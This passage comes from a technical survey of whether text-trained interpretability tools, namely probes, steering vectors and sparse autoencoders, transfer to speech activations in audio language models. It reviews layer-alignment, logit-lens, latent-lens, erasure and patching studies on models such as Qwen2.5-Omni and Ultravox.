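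The gap also depends heavily on the task, which limits what any single alignment score can predict. For Qwen2.5-Omni, Cui and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.1 points on six common question sets and 19.7 points on mathematics. The mathematics gap grew from 7.9 points on elementary questions to 32.6 on college questions.

### Alignment without equal function

Hsu and colleagues measured closeness and also asked whether aligned activations lead to the same answer. They tested four models on SpeechMMLU, a set of spoken knowledge questions, and on reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They computed CKA between the speech activations at each layer and the text activations at every layer.

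| Model | Gap on SpeechMMLU (points) | Gap on BBH (points) | Middle-layer alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear band |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear band |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 | High almost everywhere |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | Absent |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech activations from layers 0 to 9 aren't close to text activations from any layer. Similarity rises from layer 10 to 21 and forms a broad band, where each speech layer matches about six text layers almost equally well on SpeechMMLU. MiniCPM-o shows a similar band. In both models, similarity rose from early to middle layers by 0.09 to 0.13 more than it did with shuffled text positions, so word order matters.

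Those scores compare positions within one question. A harmfulness probe has to tell one question from another, and the evidence there is weaker. Hsu and colleagues computed CKA across 100 questions, using one activation per question. On SpeechMMLU, CKA rose more for correctly paired questions than for wrongly paired ones, by 0.03 in one model and 0.05 in the other. On BBH, the difference was close to zero for both models.

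LLaMA-Omni suggests that high CKA does not guarantee good performance on speech. Its CKA scores were between 0.40 and 0.82 across nearly all pairs of layers, yet it had the largest gap on SpeechMMLU. Part of that gap may be due to formatting, since the scoring program could not parse an answer to 114 of 300 spoken questions in a follow-up run.

For Qwen2-Audio, the best CKA in speech layers 10 to 21 never exceeded 0.07 on SpeechMMLU or 0.13 on BBH. The small gap between spoken and written performance on BBH doesn't show that the model handles speech well, because it was close to guessing on the written questions too. Xiang and colleagues found that cosine similarity rises with depth in the same model, but this and the low CKA can both be true. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) reports that near the top of Qwen2-Audio, audio positions across a whole recording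 become very similar to one another. A large common component like this can raise the cosine between averages, whereas CKA subtracts it before comparing activations.

Hsu and colleagues computed an *answer margin* at every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. They passed the activation at the readout position through the model's output layer and subtracted the probability of the most probable wrong option from that of the right one. Of 1,000 BBH questions, the model answered 233 correctly only in text and 107 only in speech. Averaged over layers 23 to 28, the text margin was 0.135 higher than the speech margin in the first group, and the speech margin was 0.230 higher in the second. Some difference near the end is almost guaranteed, because the groups are defined by which format produced the right answer. The useful finding is that the difference appears after the layers where speech and text activations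 are most alike.

Attention in these late layers also covers more positions for speech than for text. At the readout position, covering 90% of the model's attention took 3.7 times as many positions for speech, compared with 2.2 times in layers 7 to 21. To test whether this matters, Hsu and colleagues sharpened attention over the audio in layers 23 to 28. They gave more weight to the positions that already had the most, and kept each attention head's total weight on the audio the same. The model had to answer X or Y, and the researchers varied which answer each letter stood for and the order of the instructions.

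Sharpening late attention over the audio widened the difference between the scores for the answer letters X and Y in all four set-ups, by 0.008 to 0.033. The same change in layers 12 to 17 did so clearly in only one set-up, and moving the sharpened weights to random audio positions did so in none. Spreading out attention over written questions had the opposite effect in all four. This is causal evidence that late attention affects how firmly the model picks a letter, but it doesn't show that sharper attention makes answers more correct. When X and Y swapped meanings, the model kept the same underlying answer only 60% to 85% of the time.

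Matching the statistics of speech activations to those of text can reduce a model's accuracy. In an exploratory test, Hsu and colleagues rescaled Qwen2.5-Omni's speech activations to have the mean and standard deviation of text activations. Rescaling at the input layer lowered accuracy on BBH from 62.3% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Rescaling at the last layer lowered it only to 61.2%. The later layers had evidently learned to work with unscaled speech inputs. When using a text-trained SAE, it is therefore safer to rescale a copy of the speech activations for the SAE and leave those in the model unchanged.

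### Choosing a layer

Most of the evidence suggests that speech and text activations are closest in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Verma and colleagues used 636 recordings and their transcripts to test LLaMA-Omni, and found the highest U-Score at layer 21 of 32, with layers 20 to 23 all scoring well. Sternberg and colleagues' interleaved models have text-like states from about layer 2 to layer 25. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) reports training experiments that added a loss pulling speech activations towards those of a frozen text model at one layer. Applying the loss halfway up the network improved performance by 7.4 points, compared with 4.4 points three quarters of the way up and 1.7 a quarter of the way up. Matching the input embeddings lowered performance by 1.6 points.

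The layer where a tool is applied must also contain the information the tool reads. Hsu and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 34 subjects a question was about. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on speech rose from 13% at the input to 71% by layer 10, where accuracy on text was 70%. Before layer 10, even a probe trained on speech would do poorly. These results only give an upper limit on how well a text-trained probe could do on speech, because they don't test whether one probe works on both formats.

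It makes sense to use a tool at the layer where it was fitted and to look for another layer only if that fails. Hsu and colleagues compared what each layer adds to the activation, instead of the activation itself, and found that every speech layer was most similar to the text layer with the same number. The cosine was about 0.3, compared with 0.03 for other layers. This result is evidence against moving a tool to another layer on the basis of a broad CKA band.

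A U-Score curve can narrow the choice to a few layers if it is computed at the same token positions the tool uses. We can learn little from averages over a whole question about a refusal direction read at the readout position. Speech and text prompts share the same template token at that position, so even unrelated prompts may have a high cosine similarity, which makes the mismatched baseline especially important there.

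For a probe or steering vector with direction $d$, a more direct check than the general measures is to compute $d^{\mathsf{T}}s_i$ and $d^{\mathsf{T}}t_i$ for each recording and its text, then compare the two lists of numbers. If they rise and fall together, the direction still separates the same prompts. If the speech values are all higher or lower by a similar amount, the threshold needs refitting, and if their spread is different, the scale does too. If the lists are unrelated, as in the four-prompt example, the direction doesn't fit speech at that layer, regardless of the CKA score.

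A good match on this check shows only what a probe can read. A steering vector added at layer 15 acts through all the layers above it, which in Qwen2.5-Omni include those where speech and text answers diverge. The same vector can therefore change a written conversation without changing a spoken one, so the final choice of steering layer has to be based on how the model behaves on recordings.

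## Testing whether speech activations contain readable text

Similarity scores don't show what speech and text activations have in common. A more concrete test is to try to read a word from the activation at an audio position. If a method built only from text can do this, the network is turning speech into something like its own text states, which text-trained probes, SAEs and steering vectors could act on. If only a method trained on speech succeeds, the information is there, but perhaps in a form that text tools can't use. Sternberg and colleagues call it *implicit transcription* when the written form of the words being heard appears inside the network.

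### Three ways to read a word

The *logit lens* treats an intermediate activation as if it were the last one. A language model normally ends by normalising its final activation and multiplying it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same two steps to the activation $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at audio position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

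If the speaker says "Paris" and the token for "Paris" comes out near the top, the lens has decoded the word. The method needs no training, and *AudioLens* (2025) already used it to find the layers where speech models identify attributes of a sound. But the lens only picks up information along the directions the output matrix uses, so it works better on late layers than early ones, and a failure to decode a word is weak evidence that the word is missing.

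The *latent lens* compares an activation with other activations instead. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues developed it for models that process images in *LatentLens* (2026). They ran about three million captions through a language model, stored the activation of every token at eight layers, and looked up the stored activations closest to the activation at each image position. Across 15 models, an AI judge found 68% of image positions interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens. In nine of those models, training had changed only the projector, so a frozen language model can convert non-text input into a text-like form that the logit lens mostly misses. These results are indirect evidence about speech, but they are a good reason not to rely on the logit lens alone.

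Sternberg and colleagues simplified the method. For each word $w$ they collected $n_w$ occurrences in written text, averaged the activations at each layer, and ranked the words by their cosine with the speech activation:

$$t_w^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{k=1}^{n_w} h_{w,k}^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_i^{(\ell)}(w) = \cos\big(h_i^{(\ell)},\, t_w^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Averaging blurs the different meanings of words such as "bank". The advantage of the latent lens is that its averages come entirely from text, and the researchers applied them to speech unchanged. This is the closest this literature comes to testing a text-fitted word probe at audio positions.

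The third reader is a linear probe trained on speech activations. Its possible outputs are 10,000 common tokens plus the test words. Because it is fitted to speech, its performance serves as a ceiling for the other two readers.

### Words in the middle of interleaved models

Sternberg and colleagues first added up the logit-lens probabilities of all text tokens and of all speech tokens at each layer. In their main model, built on Llama 3.2 3B, speech tokens dominate up to layer 2. Text tokens then dominate until about layer 25, and speech tokens dominate again in layers 26 to 28, where the model has to produce its next speech unit. With written input, text tokens dominate throughout. The text vocabulary is far larger than the set of 500 speech units, which could have biased the sums toward text, but the pattern was the same when they counted only the 200 most probable tokens.

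Activations could shift towards text tokens but for the wrong words, so the researchers measured recall. Recall is the share of spoken words that appeared among a reader's top ten candidates at any position within the word and at any layer. They used 282 short synthetic prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and 2,100 natural utterances from seven collections.

| Model | Speech | Logit lens | Latent lens | Speech-trained probe |
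|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one third interleaved | Synthetic | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| | Natural | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, two thirds interleaved | Synthetic | 49.0% | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| | Natural | 57.7% | 51.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, one third interleaved | Synthetic | 32.9% | 58.7% | 87.1% |
| | Natural | 40.8% | 43.6% | 88.0% |

Control words of similar frequency scored far lower, at about 15% on synthetic speech and 6% to 7% on natural speech with the latent lens, and at most 13% with the probe. So the spoken words are readable from the activations for both synthetic and natural speech.

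The latent lens did worse on natural speech than on synthetic speech in all three models, while the other two readers did better. Dividing the latent lens's score by the probe's, after subtracting the control scores from both, gives a transfer ratio, which is rough because the two readers use different word lists. For the first model, the ratio is $(68.1-14.8)/(87.7-9.3)$, or 0.68, on synthetic speech and 0.42 on natural speech. Natural speech also has a larger vocabulary, so the latent lens probably had more candidate words, which would explain some of the drop.

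Latent-lens recall also depends heavily on the type of recording. In the same model, it ranged from 24.5% on spoken Wikipedia articles to 76.3% on VCTK, a collection of read sentences, while the probe stayed between 82% and 97%. A text-fitted tool that works on short synthetic prompts could therefore lose much of its accuracy on long, information-heavy speech, even though a speech-trained probe can still find the words.

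These recall figures also combine all layers, whereas an SAE or probe usually runs at one. Of the words the logit lens recovered at least once in the main model, 38% stayed readable for five or more consecutive layers and only 11% for 15 or more, so a tool fixed at one layer will miss some words that are readable a few layers away.

The words the logit lens finds may be provisional. It first decoded "kingdom" as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack" before reaching the full word, and it sometimes ended on "line" for "lime". It also decoded words that nobody had spoken. In the main model, it recovered the next word 24% of the time and, at the end of a prompt, the correct answer 42% of the time. A text-fitted SAE's feature for "London" could therefore become active during a question about the capital of the United Kingdom. This wouldn't be an error, since a text model can also anticipate the answer,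 but it means that a count of active features can't be used as a record of the words spoken.

### The training that produces readable text

To find out where implicit transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained several versions of the Llama model with the same set-up and number of steps. They varied the training data and whether training started from a trained text model or from random weights.

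| Starting point | Audio training data | Interleaved share | Logit-lens recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved | 1/3 | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved | 2/3 | 49.1% |
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved | 5/6 | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, kept separate | None | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | None | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, kept separate | None | 5.8% |
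| Random weights | Speech, text and interleaved | 1/3 | 2.2% |

The published model, which uses the recipe in the first row, reached 62% recall. Recall stayed under 6% in models that lacked either text pretraining or interleaving. Text pretraining creates text states that the network can reuse for speech. Interleaving encourages that reuse because predicting a written word after a stretch of speech depends on what the speech was about.

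The model with a 5/6 interleaved share had both ingredients and still scored 2.7%. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving may leave too little pure speech and pure text, but they didn't test this explanation. They also used only the logit lens for this comparison, so the low score might mean that the model stores words in a form the output matrix doesn't match. Running the latent lens and a probe on the 5/6 model would test this.

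Among the models studied, those with higher recall also tended to be better at preferring true spoken statements over false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This is consistent with readable text helping a model use knowledge it learned from text, but it could equally reflect better overall training, which would raise both scores.

### Readable text in projector models

Models such as Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio learn from recordings paired with written answers, so results from interleaved models are only indirect evidence about them. Speech resembles text loosely at best when it enters the backbone. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked up the text token nearest to each projector output in SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. At most about half of the spoken words had a recognisable counterpart among these tokens, and the counterpart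 often wasn't the word itself. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper encoders, it was frequently an English translation or a word with a related meaning. In Phi-4-Multimodal, it was more often a string of sound-alike fragments, such as "desider" for the Italian "desiderio". They suspect that Whisper's translation training explains the difference.

Billa applied the logit lens to 1,000 utterances in two of these models and measured the share of decoded tokens that appear anywhere in the transcript.

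| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| 24 | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| 28 | 17.4% | 22.6% |
| 31 | 34.2% | 21.8% |

Text emerges much later in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio than in the interleaved models. This is probably in part because the interleaved models have to return to speech units before their output, while Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio only produce text. Billa's figures aren't comparable with the recall that Sternberg and colleagues report, because Billa scored the decoded tokens and they scored the spoken words. Billa's figures also don't control for common words like "the", which turn up in most transcripts. The comparison between Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio is loose, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

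The last layer needs particular care because a frozen text backbone has learned to predict the next token there, so the lens may show a predicted next word instead of the word just spoken. Billa gives the example of "the House of Commons in July", decoded from a recording that mentions the House of Commons on 27 April 1992. That looks more like a plausible continuation than a mishearing. Either way, the model must have processed "House of Commons" as language.

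Billa also trained probes on speech to recover characters. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe recovered about half the characters at layer 0 and again at layer 16, where the logit lens found almost nothing. So Qwen2-Audio has spelling-like information from the start, but not in a form that its output matrix can decode. A text-fitted tool could fail on such activations even though they contain all the information it needs. In Ultravox, the same kind of probe recovered only 3% of characters at layer 0 and 20% at layer 31. Ultravox answers spoken questions well, so the information must be there, but it is probably spread over several positions, which a position-by-position probe can't pick up.

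Matching against a transcript can also undercount readable text when that text is in another language. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a newer, 48-layer relative of Qwen2.5-Omni. Across 948 clips with English prompts, 38.5% of the top readings that were real words were Chinese. The Chinese word for "music" came top in 30% of music clips and 6% of the others, so these readings weren't just common Chinese tokens. Billa's method would count a Chinese reading as a miss, and Billa did find fragmented, multilingual output in Qwen2-Audio. An SAE feature for a concept might still respond correctly if it responds to the concept in both languages.

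Fan and colleagues also checked that the readings came from the sound by changing only the recording and keeping the written question and answer options identical. From the middle layers, the lens picked the right option 40.0% of the time with the real clip, 32.2% with another clip of the same category and 21.8% with silence, against 25% for guessing. The effect is real but small, and even with the real clip, the median rank of the right answer was 2,297 out of about 152,000 tokens. Most of the clips contained sounds other than speech. The same contrast between real audio and silence appeared in Qwen2.5-Omni.

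Fan and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary speech input, using 87 trivia questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly when they were written and wrongly when they were spoken. The correct answer was readable in the middle layers for 83% of the written versions and 62% of the spoken ones. So in some of the failures the correct answer was not readable in those layers, while in others it was readable and the model still replied wrongly.

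### Does the model use the text?

If a speech model answers from an internal transcript, it should behave much like a pipeline that transcribes the recording and passes the text to the same language model. Billa found high agreement between Ultravox and such a pipeline, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for classifying news by topic, 0.78 for commonsense questions and 0.75 for the sentiment of film reviews. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they gave the same wrong label 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so the mistakes came mostly from the language model that both systems use.

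Agreement for Qwen2-Audio was lower, from 0.54 on sentiment to 0.85 on news topics. Billa concludes that the model processes speech differently, but the comparison pipeline used Qwen2-7B, which is probably the wrong backbone and may explain some of the disagreement. High agreement is also limited evidence, because when the words are enough to answer a question, any system that understands them should give similar answers, whatever its activations look like.

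Billa's next, more direct test gives a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B the text that the logit lens decodes at Ultravox's last layer, along with the same instructions Ultravox received. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox at a kappa of 0.94, even though only about a third of the decoded tokens were in the transcript. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, agreement fell to 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51%, close to chance, while Ultravox scored 84%. On commonsense questions, the copy scored 33% and Ultravox 67%. Ultravox clearly used information that the decoded text had lost, such as negation and word order. Speech activations may therefore contain enough information for a text-fitted topic probe but not for a probe that makes finer distinctions.

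To test whether the model depends on the text, Billa erased it. LEACE, the erasure method, finds the directions from which a linear classifier could predict a label and removes them with as small a change as possible. Billa labelled recordings by their first word, which gave 159 directions to remove, and erased them at nine layers at once so that the model couldn't recover the information from a layer left alone. Two milder versions removed information about individual characters. These are the accuracies for Ultravox:

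| What Billa erased | Dimensions | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| First word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Character at each moment | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% |
| *Expected from guessing* | – | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Qwen2-Audio also fell to 0% on all tasks when Billa erased the first-word directions. Erasing random directions had a much smaller effect, and Billa takes the two results together as proof that text representations are causally necessary.

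The 0% scores suggest broken output more than a missing transcript. A model that had lost the transcript but still worked could pick one of the two sentiments at random and be right about half the time, but this model almost never gave a usable correct label. The erasure also ran at every step of writing the answer, so it affected the model's own words, and a language model presumably needs directions that identify words to write anything.

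The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches only the number of dimensions. Ultravox's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 159 random ones contain about 4% of a typical vector's squared length. Directions that predict words may contain far more. Billa also had to switch off part of the method. With $P$ as the projection onto the erased directions and $\mu$ as the mean activation, the standard and modified versions are

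$$x' = x - P(x-\mu) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x - Px$$

The standard version sets the erased part to its average value, and the modified one sets it to zero. Suppose all activations have a value near 10 along an erased direction, and words move that value up or down by 1. The standard version removes only the differences of 1, while the modified version also removes the 10. Billa made the change because the average came from audio positions, and applying it to the text the model was writing caused the model to collapse. That is a fair reason, but the collapse also shows how easily this kind of intervention breaks the model.

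The milder erasures are more informative. Removing information about the character at each moment lowered sentiment accuracy from 86% to 64%, so the model could still partly do that task, but its accuracy on news topics fell well below chance. A cleaner test would erase only at audio positions, compare the results with erasing random directions that remove the same amount of variance, and repeat the procedure with written questions. If accuracy on written questions also collapsed, the erasure would have damaged language processing in general.

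*Activation patching* disrupts the network less because it inserts activations that the network itself produced. Fan and colleagues took ten clips that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly with the audio and incorrectly with the audio blanked out. They then copied activations from the run with audio into the blanked run, at the audio positions only. Copying a band of early layers restored all ten answers, the middle layers restored nine, and the last fifth of the layers restored none. So the model uses what is at the audio positions, and it has finished doing so before the last layers. But patching copies the whole activation, including anything that isn't text-like, so it doesn't show that the model uses the readable text in particular.

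There is good evidence that speech models build something like text, but the evidence that their answers depend on it is weaker than the zeros in Billa's results suggest. This weakness matters more for steering than for probes.

### Full-duplex models

Moshi-style models are a harder case because they have no text stream for the user's speech. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the user's words appearing as text inside PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model. While a user said "explain their pros and cons", the model's text output was mostly padding, but its middle layers decoded as "pro" at "their", and as "con" and "cons" at "and". These layers predicted the user's next word, as a text model would when reading the sentence.

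These are a few examples, with no recall figures or control words. Chang and colleagues measured the effect over 100 conversations using the probability of the user's next audio token, so their results show that the network follows the user's speech but not that it does so in text. The pattern disappears in the final layers because they have to produce the model's own output, even if that is silence.

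Interruptions create another problem. When the user started talking while PersonaPlex was speaking, the middle layers took seven or eight steps, about 0.6 seconds, to switch to following the user. The model named the first word of the user's question in 40% of its replies after an interruption and in 74% without one. A text-fitted tool that reads these layers would probably miss the same words. There would also be no simple way to tell from its output whether a word came from the user or from the model's own speech.

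### Layers, positions and models that favour transfer

The first layers are a poor place for a text-fitted tool in every design tested. In the interleaved models, recall at individual layers peaks in the later middle layers and drops sharply near the output, so a tool is best applied below the final switch back to speech. The best layers are less clear in projector models. The logit lens reads most text at or near the top of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, but it favours late layers in general, and Hsu and colleagues found that spoken and written questions lead to different answers near the top of Qwen2.5-Omni. In Qwen3-Omni, the contrast between real audio and silence was clearest between about 35% and 80% of the way up, which is a sensible range to start with in a projector model. None of these studies ran the latent lens on Ultravox, which would be an easy way to find out whether its middle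 layers are more text-like than the logit lens suggests.

Fan and colleagues found the relevant concept at only 4% to 30% of audio positions in the middle layers, so a randomly chosen position will often look like noise. For tools that look for particular words or concepts, this favours taking the tool's strongest response across positions rather than the average.

Tools that read the whole request can use the readout position, if the information has arrived by the chosen layer. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) replaced recordings with silence and then restored the original activations at text positions, one layer at a time or at a single position. Restoring the last prompt position had the largest effect in all five models. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, restoring the text positions had almost no effect before about layer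 18 of 32. In two DeSTA models the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it came earlier still. The questions were about animals, emotion, gender and language, so information about spoken words may arrive at other depths. If it follows the same pattern, a probe at layer 12 of Qwen2-Audio's readout position would have nothing to detect, even if it transfers well from text to speech.

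Ultravox is the best candidate for reusing text-trained tools. Its backbone is frozen, it behaves almost like a transcription pipeline, and its activations become increasingly readable as text. Interleaved models trained with a moderate share of mixed data have the best direct evidence of readable text at audio positions, but their weights have changed, so a tool fitted on the original text model might need refitting. Qwen2-Audio is riskier because readable text appears late and inconsistently, and the model aligns weakly with written input. For full-duplex models, the evidence justifies trying a text tool in the middle layers but not yet relying on one.

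## Running a text-trained sparse autoencoder on speech

Ultravox's backbone is frozen, so an SAE trained on the original text model will run unchanged on its audio positions. It is not known whether the active features would still match their labels. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a text-trained SAE on audio input and reported how well it worked, including the SAEs in the three best-known public collections, Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. The nearest evidence comes from SAEs trained directly on audio models and from text-trained SAEs applied to images. The image studies also provide most of a procedure that could work for speech.

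### Matching the dictionary to the backbone

An SAE fits only the model and layer whose activations it was trained to reconstruct. *$S^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants on scientific questions, lists the text models that several speech models are built on. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen-Scope's SAEs cover the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

| Speech model | Backbone | Matching collection | Remaining mismatch |
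|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox v0.6, 8B version | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | Llama Scope | Base model versus chat model |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | Llama Scope | The same, and the input includes a transcript |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B-A3B | Qwen3 | Qwen-Scope | Base versus chat, and probably changed weights |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio, Step-Audio-2-mini | Qwen2.5 | None of the three | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | None of the three | – |

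Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, which much of the similarity research used, have no matching sparse autoencoders in these collections. Gemma Scope was trained on Gemma 2, which none of these speech models uses. Running Llama Scope on Ultravox is the cleanest first test.

Llama Scope was trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while speech models usually start from the chat version. This difference may not matter much. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that SAEs from base models largely transfer to fine-tuned ones. It is still worth running the SAE on written prompts first, because if it reconstructs their activations badly, the audio input isn't the cause.

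Reading activations from the wrong layer or scaling them incorrectly can also ruin a test. Layer numbering varies, and an SAE for the output of layer 15 must be given the vector that layer 16 receives. Some SAEs need activations scaled to a standard norm. For example, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* stores a scaling factor with each SAE, and the errors caused by omitting it would look like a failure to transfer.

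### Recording audio and text positions separately

A hook is a short piece of code that copies activations while the model runs. For speech, it should keep activations from the audio positions separate from those at the text positions that follow the audio.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, provide the closest precedent for running a text-trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) on speech. They connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 2B chat model, trained only a linear projector between them, and ran unmodified Gemma Scope SAEs at every layer. They measured the 256 image positions and the text positions separately. As a baseline, they gave the language model a text-only prompt containing the same information. They left out the first token of the sequence because its activation often has an unusually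 large norm.

Images have no exact text equivalent, so the baseline for images had to include the expected answer in the prompt as background information. A baseline for speech is easier to build because the transcript has the same words as the recording.

When they checked labels, Venhoff and colleagues left out the text positions after the image, because the written question can activate relevant features by itself. The same would happen if a recording about medicine came with the instruction "Answer this medical question". If only template tokens follow the recording, the audio must have activated any feature specific to its content. Batra and colleagues checked for this problem in their image study by replacing the written question with a neutral one, and only about 60% of their candidate features for spatial relations stayed active.

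### What to measure

*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE rebuilds. For one group of positions $m$, such as all audio positions, with mean activation $\mu_m$, it is

$$\mathrm{EV}_m = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\in m}\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_{i\in m}\|x_i-\mu_m\|^2}$$

A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the mean. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) calculate the score against each modality's own mean. The choice of mean can change the score substantially. Suppose the speech and text means are 10 apart, speech activations have a variance of 1 around their own mean, and the SAE's average squared error on them is 0.5. Against the speech mean, the score is 0.5. Against the mean of an equal mix of speech and text, the average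 squared distance of the speech activations rises to 26 and the score to 0.98, although the SAE still misses half of the variation between audio positions.

Venhoff and colleagues report the plain squared error instead, which, like Euclidean distance, rises simply because activations get longer.

Even very high explained variance doesn't guarantee interpretable features. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven audio encoders with transcoders, sparse networks that predict one layer from another. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance, but this did not make their features interpretable.

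The number of *active features per position* is a second check. If an SAE normally uses 50 features for a text token but uses 500 for an audio position, it is probably approximating an unfamiliar vector with many poorly fitting features, and their individual labels mean little. This check doesn't work for a TopK SAE, which always keeps the same number of features, unless its developers have converted it to fixed thresholds.

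*Silent* features are active on written prompts but never on recordings of those prompts. *Always-on* features are active at nearly every audio position, whatever the speaker says. Activation rates per position are hard to compare between speech and text because a spoken question takes up many more positions than a written one. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026), a study of SAEs trained on the audio encoders Whisper and HuBERT, also reports the share of clips in which a feature is active at least once. This share is easier to compare with text, though the extra positions in a recording still give a noisy feature more chances to become active.

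Aparin and colleagues also use an overlap score to compare features from two SAEs. It divides the number of items on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is active. The same score could compare one feature's behaviour on speech and text. If a feature is active on the written version of 40 items and the spoken version of 30, and 20 of those items are counted in both groups, the score is 20/50, or 0.4.

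Image studies often remove always-on features before looking at labels. Venhoff and colleagues dropped every feature that was active on more than 5% of their images or 0.5% of the text used for labelling. Filtering makes the remaining labels easier to read but hides one of the main ways an SAE can fail on a new kind of input, so a speech study should report how many features its filter removes.

The last measure is whether a feature's *text label fits the audio* that activates it. Venhoff and colleagues took the three most active features for each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' labels strongly matched something in the image. Because only one of the three labels has to match, a vague label can easily count as a success. For speech, the judge needs only the transcript, and scoring the same labels against transcripts of other recordings would show how often they match by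 chance.

Koriagin and colleagues use a stricter test. They write a label from a feature's five strongest examples, mix weaker examples with examples from other features, and have a language model score how well each fits the label. The result is an AUROC, the probability that an example of the feature scores higher than an example from another feature. Guessing would give 0.5. To test whether a feature's meaning transfers from text to speech, a researcher would keep the original text label and score it on short audio clips. Koriagin and colleagues use one-second clips centred on the position where the feature is active, because a single position lasts 40 milliseconds, which is too short to hear a word.

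A functional test is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check whether the model still answers correctly. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Line of Sight* with SAEs they had trained on both images and text in the vision model LLaVA-NeXT. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced activations at the image positions, but dropped to near chance when they replaced them at all positions. A speech study should therefore test the speech positions and the remaining positions separately as well as together.

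### How scale and offset break a feature

In an SAE that uses thresholds, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation and a feature's encoder direction, then adds a bias. The feature is active if the result is above its threshold. In an invented example, a feature labelled "London" has a bias of −1.0 and a threshold of 2.0. When the word appears in text, the dot product is 4.0, so the result is 3.0 and the feature is active. Without the word, the dot product is 0.5, so the result is −0.5 and the feature is inactive.

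| | Same as text | Scaled by 0.6 | Offset of 3.0 along the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London" present | 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0, active | 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, silent | 7.0 − 1.0 = 6.0, active |
| "London" absent | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, silent | 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, silent | 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, active |

If speech activations are 0.6 times as long as text activations, the feature never becomes active, because the bias and threshold don't shrink with them. If speech adds a constant offset along the feature's direction, the feature is active at every audio position, including pauses, which makes its label look wrong. Its value is still 3.5 higher when the word is present, as in text, so the feature has kept all its information and only the cut-off is wrong.

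A change of direction can produce the same numbers as a change of length. Suppose the speech activation is as long as the text one, but the part that encodes "London" has turned about 53 degrees away from the feature's direction. The cosine of that angle is 0.6, so the product is again 2.4 and the feature does not activate. Multiplying the activation by 1/0.6 would make it activate, but would also enlarge the rest of the activation and could activate unrelated features. Comparing the typical lengths of speech and text activations shows which explanation is more likely.

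A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features instead of applying a threshold. Scaling the activations changes which features it keeps only because the biases don't scale too. An offset in the activations does more damage, because each feature it turns on for every input takes one of the limited places. If 20 of 50 places go to these features, only 30 are left for what the speaker is saying.

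### SAEs trained on audio models

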